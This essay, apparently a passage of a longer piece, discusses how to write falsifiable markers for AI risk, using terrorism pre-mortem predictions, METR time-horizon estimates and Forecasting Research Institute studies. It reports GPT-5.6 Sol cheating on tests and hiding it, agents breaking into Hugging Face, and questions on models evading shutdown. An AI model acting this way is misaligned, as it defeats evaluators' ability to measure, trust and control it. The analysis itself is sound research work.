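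A plateau would make future models less worrying than many people expect, but it wouldn't make existing ones safer. Developers of open-weight models could keep catching up with today's leaders, and people who wanted to misuse a model would have more time to learn to use it effectively.

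## How is a marker written so that it can fail?

A marker is an observation that someone names in advance, with a threshold, a date and a judge, and that would count for or against a claim. "LLMs will become physically dangerous" is a poor prediction because it has no threshold, date or judge, so nothing could refute it.

In an October interview, Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper came close to giving a marker that can fail. He said that open-weight models stay about six months behind closed ones, so we might expect an open-weight model with the hacking abilities of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas. His prediction has a rough date, but two people could still disagree in January about whether it had come true. The table shows one way to complete it, with invented figures.

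| Part | In this marker | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | How often a model completes a simulated attack on a company network | Each side picks the meaning of "hacking abilities" that suits it |
| Threshold | At least half of GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate | Any progress can pass for a hit, and any gap for a miss |
| Instrument | AISI's "The Last Ones", 40 attempts per model | An easier test, or a few lucky attempts, changes the answer |
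| Conditions | An open-weight model with its refusals trained away, in the same harness as Sol, with no human help | A better harness or a skilled helper earns the pass |
| Deadline | Released by 31 December 2026, tested by the end of March | A failure only ever means "not yet" |
| Judge | AISI | People with a stake in the result score it themselves |
| Claim | Open-weight models trail closed ones by about six months at hacking | People cite the result as evidence about something else, such as deaths |
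| Weight | A pass raises a 50% belief in the claim to 80%, and a failure lowers it to 20% | The losing side decides afterwards that the result never mattered |

The weight of a pass as evidence comes from its likelihood ratio, which is 4 here because a pass has an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false.

The test conditions matter because testing only the original version of an open model, with its safeguards in place, would understate what an attacker can get. The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) describes a benchmark by the group Tech Against Terrorism, which put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models. About a third of the responses contained usable help. Two open models stripped of their safety training complied with 89% and 100% of the dangerous requests. Casper says that removing the safeguards from an open model costs a few thousand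 dollars at most, and that Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that people have already "uncensored".

The same benchmark shows why a marker needs a precise definition of the quantity it measures. In one set of results, 57% of responses were refusals, but another 15% opened with a refusal or a warning and then supplied everything the user asked for. A scoring program that looked only at the opening words might have reported a refusal rate of up to 72%.

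A good judge may not be free to publish its findings. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement, and disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. The account may still be accurate, but if a company can block a result, we should expect to see fewer unwelcome ones. The terms should therefore commit the judge to publishing whatever the result.

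The terms should also exclude routine events that would technically satisfy the marker. The 2025 State of AI Report predicted a security incident involving AI severe enough for NATO or the United Nations to call an emergency meeting. The UN Security Council already holds scheduled debates on AI, so those shouldn't count. An emergency meeting is easy to verify, but it measures how governments react, and they might meet over an attack that hurt nobody.

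### Nine predictions about the first major attack

Casper is also an author of *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and ask why. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions, which the authors call falsifiable, about how the attack may occur.

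Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold is clear, but the rules need more detail to handle real cases. In November 2025 a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. According to The National, the plotters' engineer had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research the device. On those figures the attack falls short of the threshold, and a conventional bomb is also outside the paper's scope. Casper, apparently referring to the same attack, says that people consulted models about making compounds such as ricin, a poison. The rules need to specify which counts when a group researches a poison but uses a bomb.

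A marker also needs to define what counts as a single attack. Tech Against Terrorism found 30 cases of AI assistance to terrorist plots, with more than 70 deaths across all of them. Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites a Reuters report that one criminal used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. If each break-in cost $20 million, the campaign would pass $1 billion, though no single break-in would.

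The scope excludes conventional weapons, which groups that use LLMs already use to kill people. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to give conventional threats similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. A marker can leave out conventional weapons, but then a lack of recorded incidents is not evidence about the threat from them.

In the interview, Casper says he thinks two things about a major attack are fairly easy to predict. One is the means, which he expects to be biological, chemical or cyber. This prediction can't fail if only those three kinds of attack count as major. If the judge counts terrorist attacks of every kind, a drone attack that passed the threshold first would refute it.

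He also expects the attackers to use an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. Only an attack through a well-protected closed model would refute this, and after such an attack most people would conclude that the protection had been poor. A judge could prevent that by publishing a list of well-protected closed models every six months, based on how long experts took to get past their safeguards.

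Attackers may also use several models at once. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* describes a hacking campaign against over 400 Latin American financial targets, in which one group relied on models from three companies (Anthropic, Moonshot AI and SpaceX). In such a case, the judge could count only the model that did the step the attackers couldn't have done themselves.

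With these repairs, the prediction could be used to test whether safeguards make a difference. Suppose that open or poorly protected models account for 30% of use. Someone who thinks safeguards make no difference should then give a 30% chance that the first major attack comes through one of them, while Casper might give 90%. An attack through one of these models would favour Casper's view by 3 to 1, and an attack through any other model would count against it by 7 to 1.

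### What if there is no attack?

Predictions about how the first major attack will happen can't be resolved until there is one. If the chance of a major attack is 5% a year, there is a 77% chance that all nine predictions will still be open after five years. Once an attack has happened, nobody will need the predictions to know that the danger was real. The predictions test a theory about which mistakes let attackers through, not whether an attack is coming. The theory is worth testing because it affects which mistakes to fix first.

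On that question, Casper says "something's eventually going to happen" but gives no deadline. He adds that the trends suggest credible risks within a year or two, if not sooner. But a risk can be credible and never lead to harm, so he wouldn't be contradicted if 2028 passed without harm. His view would be much easier to score if he gave a probability of a major attack by a stated date.

The same few facts would also settle several of the nine predictions about one attack, so the predictions are not independent tests. Nine correct predictions about one attack would be much weaker evidence than one correct prediction about each of nine attacks.

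Forecasters could get results sooner by applying the same predictions to smaller attacks, such as those that kill five people or cost $10 million. If the chance of at least one such attack in a year were 50%, there would be about a 97% chance of the predictions resolving within five years. But small attacks may happen differently from large ones. A lone amateur might use whatever chatbot is on his phone, while a well-funded group could modify an open model.

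Finally, the judge has to be able to find out whether the attackers used AI. In October, somebody attacked the refrigeration systems of French supermarkets. The Center for AI Safety reports a lot of speculation that AI was involved, but no public confirmation. Researchers at the security company Claroty used AI to develop working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes, for about $6. This shows that the attackers could have used AI, but it doesn't show that they did. When no logs survive, the judge should record the case as unresolved rather than as an attack without AI.

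### When the instrument breaks

Suppose someone had written a marker in early 2026 predicting that an OpenAI model would reach a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of June, with METR as the judge. This marker names a quantity, a threshold, an instrument, a deadline and a judge, but people would still have argued over whether it had been met. On 26 June METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the result depended on how METR scored the model's attempts to cheat.

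| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Is the 24-hour marker met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | outside the range METR trusts | Yes |

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the testing software, extracted answers it wasn't meant to see and tried to hide what it had done, and that it did this more often than any other publicly tested model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale you would stop trusting because it shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you wear boots.

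None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that stole an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting every theft as a failure may understate its ability. Counting thefts as successes gives the model credit for finding the answer key instead of doing the task. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust, and it based its view of the model on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared.

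Whoever writes the marker can deal with much of this beforehand by specifying how to score cheating and voiding the result if scoring it differently would reverse the result. They can also require the whole confidence interval to fall on one side of the threshold. The standard estimate's interval of 5 to 40 hours doesn't meet that requirement. A high rate of cheating is also evidence about how far we can trust a model to do what people intend, so it deserves a separate marker.

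Faulty questions distort scores less visibly. Audits found faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repair problems. If 15% of a test's tasks rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score 85%, and no model could reach a marker set at 90% by solving the tasks correctly. A model that did score 90% would probably have had access to the expected answers. The terms should let the judge remove faulty tasks, but the judge should choose them without knowing which models failed them.

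Training can also spoil a sound test. The questions may leak into the training data, or a developer may have a model practise on very similar ones because customers pay attention to the score. The score then rises faster than the ability it is meant to measure. In the earlier example of a realistic test with good elicitation, a pass raised the estimated probability that the model was capable from 20% to 92%. If 95% of capable models and 60% of incapable ones pass after practice, a pass raises that estimate only to 28%.

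Practice can also produce real skill, since a model that has repaired thousands of programs may have become good at repairing programs in general. The judge can check by giving it new tasks of the same kind, written after its training ended. If it scores about as well on those, the skill is real. The judge should therefore keep some tasks secret and replace them regularly.

Some instruments seem to track real abilities. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, asked whether Epoch AI should have expected the attack. Epoch had already concluded from expert assessments and hacking benchmarks that leading models could carry out this kind of attack. That is decent evidence for the benchmarks, though a dated forecast would have been better.

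### Scoring a dated forecast about biology

A forecast posted on an internet forum in the second half of 2025 gave median dates for four levels of biological capability. "Basic support" meant help with acquiring and using a weapon without advanced research, and "advanced support" meant help with the research behind a new kind of weapon. The table scores the forecast as of early December 2026.

| Level | Median date | Verdict |
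|---|---|---|
| Basic support for experts | Already reached | Plausible, but it described the present |
| Basic support for novices | Late 2025 | Unresolved |
| Advanced support for experts | Late 2026 | Unresolved |
| Advanced support for novices | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The dates are medians, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect about half the milestones to come late, and one late milestone would count little against the forecast. The bigger problem is that it is hard to tell whether a milestone has been reached at all.

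The forecaster suggested three signs for novices, taken from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute: AI would help 10% of non-experts make influenza virus, construct plausible attack plans, and help non-experts obtain worrying DNA fragments 90% of the time. Nobody appears to have published an influenza trial. The laboratory trial with 153 novices used a harmless virus and ended before the deadline. In Anthropic's later test with trained biologists, graders found none of the plans fully workable, but the plans could still have been plausible. The forecaster thought the DNA was already fairly easy to get without AI, so success there would be weak evidence of what models can do.

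RAND's studies don't settle the matter either. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that a RAND study of December 2025 found that models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. RAND's 2024 study had found no significant help with planning an attack, but the two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes. If the December study is the test, the novice forecast came true on time. It seems fairer to test the forecast by whether novices succeed in a laboratory, which leaves it open, because good guidance has already failed once to produce good laboratory results.

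Few markers come with an estimate of how much they should change a risk forecast, but the survey gives one for its three signs combined. If AI could do all three things, the median expert biologist would raise their estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe from 0.3% to 2.3%, and the median superforecaster would raise theirs from 0.38% to 3%.

For experts, the forecaster's two signs were developers announcing that their models had reached the matching thresholds, and credible reports of new biological discoveries enabled by AI. The second sign sets no minimum for how important a discovery has to be or how much AI must contribute to it. By Anthropic's account, Claude gave mostly clerical help with the bird flu research in the company's misuse report, though the research sounds like the third level because, according to Big Technology, it could make the virus more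 transmissible.

One part of the forecast is easy to score. The forecaster thought some model would probably reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2026, and a handful of people on a forecasting platform put the chance at 69%. According to Transformer, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 11 hours by the time METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. That prediction was clearly correct, but METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the forecaster admitted that they are a very weak proxy for biology.

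### A worked ladder

To turn "LLMs will become physically dangerous" into a marker that can fail, we have to pick one claim, for example that by the end of 2031 an LLM will have made the difference in a chemical or biological attack that kills more than 50 people. "Made the difference" means that judges who have seen the attackers' records think the attack would probably have failed without the model.

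The markers below are illustrative, and their thresholds are invented. They are ordered from early to late, and each is paired with a result that would count against the claim.

| Marker | Deadline | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: a model reads novices' own accounts of 50 failed laboratory experiments | End of 2027 | It finds the main mistake in at least 40 | It finds the main mistake in 20 or fewer |
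| Novices: a laboratory trial with 250 people using LLMs and 250 using only the internet | End of 2028 | The 95% interval for the LLM group's advantage is entirely above zero | The interval is entirely below 10 percentage points |
| Attempts: a panel reviews attempted chemical and biological attacks | End of 2030 | An LLM made the difference in producing a working weapon at least once | The panel reviews at least 30 attempts with full records and finds no such case |
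| Attack: more than 50 deaths | End of 2031 | It happens, and an LLM made the difference | It doesn't happen |

The first two markers use the strongest model available when the test starts, without its safeguards, in a harness that can search the web and read photographs. Only the trial allows human help. A panel that both a worried forecaster and a sceptic accept would judge all four markers and publish every result. A result between the two thresholds counts as unresolved.

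If 20% of the internet group completed the trial's tasks, the trial would produce a result for the claim about 97% of the time if the true advantage were 15 points, and a result against it about 80% of the time if there were no true advantage. The panel's 30 attempts are enough to be informative, because if an LLM made the difference in one attempt in ten, the panel would have only a 4% chance of finding no such case.

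The weights depend on the reader. Suppose someone starts at 10% and assigns the probabilities below. Each row starts again from 10% because the markers overlap too much to justify multiplying their ratios.

| Marker | Chance of a result for the claim, if true / if false | Chance of a result against it, if true / if false | Estimate after a result for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 90% / 60% | 2% / 10% | 14% / 2% |
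| Novices | 70% / 25% | 10% / 40% | 24% / 3% |
| Attempts | 50% / 4% | 20% / 45% | 58% / 5% |

Good advice barely raises the estimate, because this person expects models to give it whether or not anyone dies. A working weapon raises it a great deal, but that evidence arrives only after someone has made one. The last marker settles the dated claim either way. If it isn't met by the date, that wouldn't show that LLMs could never help with such an attack, since capable people may not have tried.

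The ladder has no marker for writing an attack plan, because models can already write one. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, by Antonia Juelich in Homeland Security Newswire, reports a November finding by the US Government Accountability Office that its investigators got workable plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, including some for bombings in US cities and strikes on the electrical grid. Juelich, who also worked on the Belfer paper, adds that the cases she has studied, including Boko Haram's, have not reached the level of mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts warn about.

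Sceptics can use the third marker to test their own view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. If that is right, more and more plotters should consult chatbots while nearly all of them stick to guns, bombs and vehicles. Thirty attempts without a decisive contribution from an LLM would support the sceptics' view, and a single working chemical weapon that depended on an LLM would count against it.

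People more worried about hacked water works or armed drones need a different ladder. *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies a limit on every ladder. It sorts events into those people have observed, those they have imagined and those only God knows, and nobody can write a specific marker for the last kind. Adding one open-ended entry to each ladder would partly fix this. The entry would cover any event in which more than 50 people die and the judges find that a model made the difference.

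## Which observations would change the minds of people who disagree?

Two people can agree on how to score a marker and still not care about the result. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people spend eight weeks looking for questions that both sides of the argument about AI would care about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that they found questions that would shift the views of one side or the other, but none with an answer due by 2030 that would bring the two sides close together.

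### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 11 "concerned" people, mostly AI safety researchers, and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The study therefore provides little evidence about attacks that kill dozens or thousands.

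The method was adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting on each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four.

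The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Little of this small change came from persuasion. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned people who lowered their estimates cited the reaction of policymakers and the public.

Adversarial collaborations in other fields rarely lead participants to switch sides either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of the scholars who had taken part in such a collaboration said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

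### Four explanations for the gap

One explanation for the disagreement was that the two sides hadn't engaged enough to understand each other. Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against this. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. They acknowledge that there may be a deeper kind of understanding that takes longer.

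Another possible explanation was that the two groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They often did, but this accounted for little of the gap between their risk estimates. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would be expected to close only about 5% of it. Twenty such answers wouldn't necessarily close it all, because nobody asked participants what they would think after several surprises at once. The sceptics' low estimates also limit how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it at 1%.

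Substantial evidence supported a third explanation, that the groups had different long-term expectations. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 (88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics). They also gave similar probabilities (40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics) to at least one very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or a collapse in well-being, in the next thousand years. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100 and the sceptics most of it later. The median year in which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

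The sceptics expected such a long delay because some important tasks might still need people, robots might lag behind, and society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard. That can't explain most of the gap, though, because the groups also disagreed about how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics.

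The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The concerned group reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and expected people to do badly once AI was much more capable than humans. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred this explanation from what participants wrote and said, so it is harder to test than the forecasts. But it would explain why the sceptics were more interested in demonstrations than in arguments.

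### What is an answer worth?

To rank the questions, the institute used value of information, which is how far someone expects the answer to a question to move their estimate. Suppose a person puts the chance of a catastrophe at *p* and the chance that a question's answer is yes at *q*. Their estimate will become *p*₁ after a yes and *p*₀ after a no. The published figures follow from this formula:

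value of information = q × D(p₁, p) + (1 − q) × D(p₀, p),

where

D(x, p) = x log₁₀(x/p) + (1 − x) log₁₀((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

*D* measures how much someone changes their mind. It is zero if their estimate stays the same, and it grows as the new estimate *x* moves away from the old one. Because *D* uses logarithms, it is much larger for a change from 0.1% to 0.2% than for a change from 15% to 15.1%.

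Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who starts at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower their estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. These average back to 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7), as they must if the person is consistent. The value of the question is

0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

For comparison, an oracle who told this person whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244:

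−[0.25 log₁₀(0.25) + 0.75 log₁₀(0.75)] ≈ 0.244.

The question is therefore worth about 5.2% of the maximum. Most of that value comes from a possible yes, which is unlikely but would change the person's mind much more than a no would.

This example is close to the best the study found for a typical concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues found that each person's most valuable question had a median value of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure is higher only because it is a share of a smaller maximum. They were already nearly certain, so even learning the true answer would be expected to change their views little.

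Some popular topics were worth nothing to the median person in either group, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year and whether the government would require developers to test models before deployment. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which holds the study's data and code, gives the example of a forecaster called Eve, who sees a 15% chance that a cybersecurity breach will kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. The question is worth zero to her because her estimate of the risk from AI would be 3% whether or not the breach happened.

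That result depends on which claim Eve is forecasting. If AI had made the breach possible, the breach would be very strong evidence that LLMs can contribute to mass injury, even if it didn't change her forecast of extinction. A question may therefore be useless for forecasting one level of severity but among the best for forecasting another.

### Why an informative answer may not bring people together

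The table gives the median forecasts for five of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a group's estimates after a yes and a no needn't average to its overall estimate.

| Question, to be answered by about 2030 | Chance of yes (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned estimate after yes / no | Sceptical estimate after yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators find that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
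| Do AIs kill large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events? | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Do three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Do top superforecasters expect technology that could cause human extinction to exist by 2100? | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Does the US economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year? | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

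The question about the five researchers was the most valuable one for the concerned group and had no value for the median sceptic. It was also the question most likely to widen their disagreement. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues call Riley and Claire, Riley is the concerned one. Riley starts at 30% and would move to 15% after a yes or 33.8% after a no. Claire starts at 0.0000001% and wouldn't move after either answer. Claire thinks a yes is very unlikely, so she should expect Riley to end up more worried. When Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's forecasts, the expected gap grew from 30 percentage points to about 33.

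Similarly, the sceptics' most valuable question was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. Each group would be moved most by people like themselves changing their minds. That is reasonable if those people would change their minds only for good reasons, but a marker based on their opinions doesn't specify what those reasons would be.

The question about what evaluators find did the most to bring people together. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a concerned person and a sceptic, counting two slightly different versions. In the pair that Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate it, Yael is at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%. Yael would go up to 30.5% after a yes and down to 19.4% after a no, while Blake would barely move. The gap would therefore grow to about 30 points after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a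 no. Rosenberg and colleagues give a yes a 22% chance, between the two people's forecasts, and expect the gap to shrink from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%. (They measure this on a logarithmic scale. A plain weighted average of the two gaps gives 21.7 points.)

The gap between Yael and Blake is expected to shrink only because they disagree about how likely a yes is. Yael gives it a 31.5% chance, so she expects her estimate of the risk to stay at 22.9% on average. Blake gives it a 15% chance, and so should expect Yael's estimate to fall to about 21% on average. If they agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap in percentage points would stay the same however informative the question was, unless one of the answers made Blake more worried than Yael. A question therefore helps bring people together when they predict its answer differently but would interpret that answer in the same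 way.

Even people in the same group sometimes interpreted the same answer differently. After an hour's thought, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI events would lower their estimate to 17%. In a ten-minute forecast on a similar question, the median was 37%. Such events would show that AI was dangerous, but they might also frighten governments into acting in time. If more thought can reverse the direction of an update, we shouldn't put much weight on the exact sizes of the ten-minute updates.

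### Can interviews produce better questions?

The institute also asked experts directly what would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the probability that AI would reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 before 2100, then named events that would change this estimate, usually one for each of three dates, with each event building on the one before. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram of events and how much each would change the probability of the outcome.

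Staff turned the interviewees' answers into 75 forecasting questions, which eight superforecasters rated. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more valuable than any of the popular questions. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as valuable on average (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2050 and 2070, they were 11 times as valuable, but that result wasn't statistically significant.

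| Question | Average share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems cut many people off from assets, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that has sought power | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% |
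| Best of the popular questions: success at controlling superintelligent AI | 0.28% |

Many of the best questions are about concrete harm or the means of causing it. The top question also avoids the ambiguity that troubled the concerned group in the earlier study. Deaths could be reassuring about the future if a strong response followed, but if the response is ineffectual, both the deaths and the response are bad news. Anyone writing a marker about an AI disaster could likewise score the response separately from the harm.

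The comparison with popular questions is less impressive than it sounds. People on forecasting websites choose questions that interest them, and nobody wrote those questions to predict extinction, whereas the interviewers offered $1,000 for the most valuable ones. There were only eight raters, and they spent at most a minute on each forecast. They were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, whereas most of the experts were worried, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their views or their training. The process also took a lot of work. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) has since opened the main question and four of the most informative indicators to public forecasts, which could at least help with the small number of forecasters.

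Both studies also used an outcome so distant that no early observation could provide much evidence about it. Nearer claims should be easier to test. For example, the illustrative ladder of markers for a chemical or biological attack by the end of 2031 has a reader who starts at 10%. When the formula includes a third term for unresolved results, the test of a model's advice is worth about 6% of the maximum to that reader, the trial with novices 13%, and the review of attempted attacks 23%. These figures are based on invented probabilities, so they show only what is possible. But people who disagree about what will happen by 2100 might make more progress if they first argued about what will happen by 2031.

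### Has the leading question been answered?

The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the two groups is whether METR (formerly ARC Evals) or a similar project will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources" and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". As of early December 2026, no evaluator appears to have announced that any model meets all three criteria.

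Models have probably come closest to the first. In 2025 they succeeded more often than not in the UK AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, and devising a strategy is easier than carrying it out. The evidence on acquiring resources comes from the same simplified tests, because the break-in at Hugging Face was too brief to count as a dependable supply of computing power.

The evidence on evading shutdown is the weakest. OpenAI's agents went unidentified for a while after the attack, but nobody appears to have reported that they survived an attempt to switch them off. The malicious software that Anthropic's Mythos 5 released was not a copy of the model.

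The third criterion is also ambiguous, as a reader of the study pointed out online. It might require only that a model rent computers from several companies and start a new copy whenever somebody deletes one, which could be possible soon. Or it might require the model to break into well-guarded data centres and keep running there against opposition, which would be hard even for a team of skilled engineers. Two evaluators could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions, so whoever judges the question should choose a reading well before 2030.

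The sceptics' median forecast of a 1% chance of a yes looks much too low, because models have already made considerable progress on two of the three criteria and four years remain. Even a yes would leave the groups far apart, with medians of 25% and 1%. One sceptic objected that models might have the abilities "only barely", and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned group would even be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

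An onlooker might learn more from the answer than the participants would. The concerned group's median probability of a yes was 25 times the sceptics'. If you trust the two groups' forecasts about AI equally beforehand, a yes should raise your trust in the concerned group from 50% to about 96%. A no should lower it only to about 43%, because both groups thought a no more likely than a yes. This trust in their forecasts of what AI will be able to do by 2030 would carry over only partly to their forecasts of extinction, which also depend on how AI systems behave and how people respond.

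### Whose forecasts have been better?

A larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022 already gives some evidence of how well such people forecast AI. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. A follow-up from September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that models then achieved.

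Forecasters underestimated how well models would do in tests, but they greatly overestimated how many novices with LLMs would succeed in the laboratory trial. One trial can't establish a pattern. Still, anyone who raises a sceptic's estimate of physical danger because sceptics failed to predict the benchmark results should also take the trial into account.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports a more recent survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, conducted in April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute has said that recent benchmark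 results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

This near-agreement on dates matches what the two groups said in 2023 about powerful AI by 2100, though the participants were different. If sceptics and worried people expect AGI at about the same time, its arrival won't settle their argument. They would learn more from observing whether capable systems resist control and whether people manage to stop the ones that do.

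## How much evidence is needed before acting?

How someone should respond to a danger depends on the available responses as well as on how likely they think the danger is. If a smoke alarm wakes you at night, you may think there is only a 5% chance of a fire and still go outside, because you would lose only ten minutes. In the same way, someone who puts the risk from LLMs at 1% can sensibly support an easy precaution, and someone who puts it at 30% can sensibly oppose a burdensome one that probably wouldn't work. When two people disagree about restricting AI, it helps to find out whether they disagree about the danger or about the restriction.

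### The evidence dilemma

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may be exposed to the danger in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is most severe where scientific understanding is most limited, and they don't recommend a policy.

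One of the two mistakes can be harder to undo than the other. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if evidence of danger emerges, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. So it is reasonable to ask for more evidence of safety before a developer publishes a model's weights than before it offers limited access.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Lawyers also advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court. And a system can work well until it fails, as the space shuttle Challenger did for nine missions before the 1986 disaster.

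Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison with AI is weaker than it looks, because the doctor was dismissing strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. For many of the feared AI attacks, the evidence doesn't exist yet, even though some people ask for it in bad faith.

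Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they distinguish substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient, while process rules govern how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

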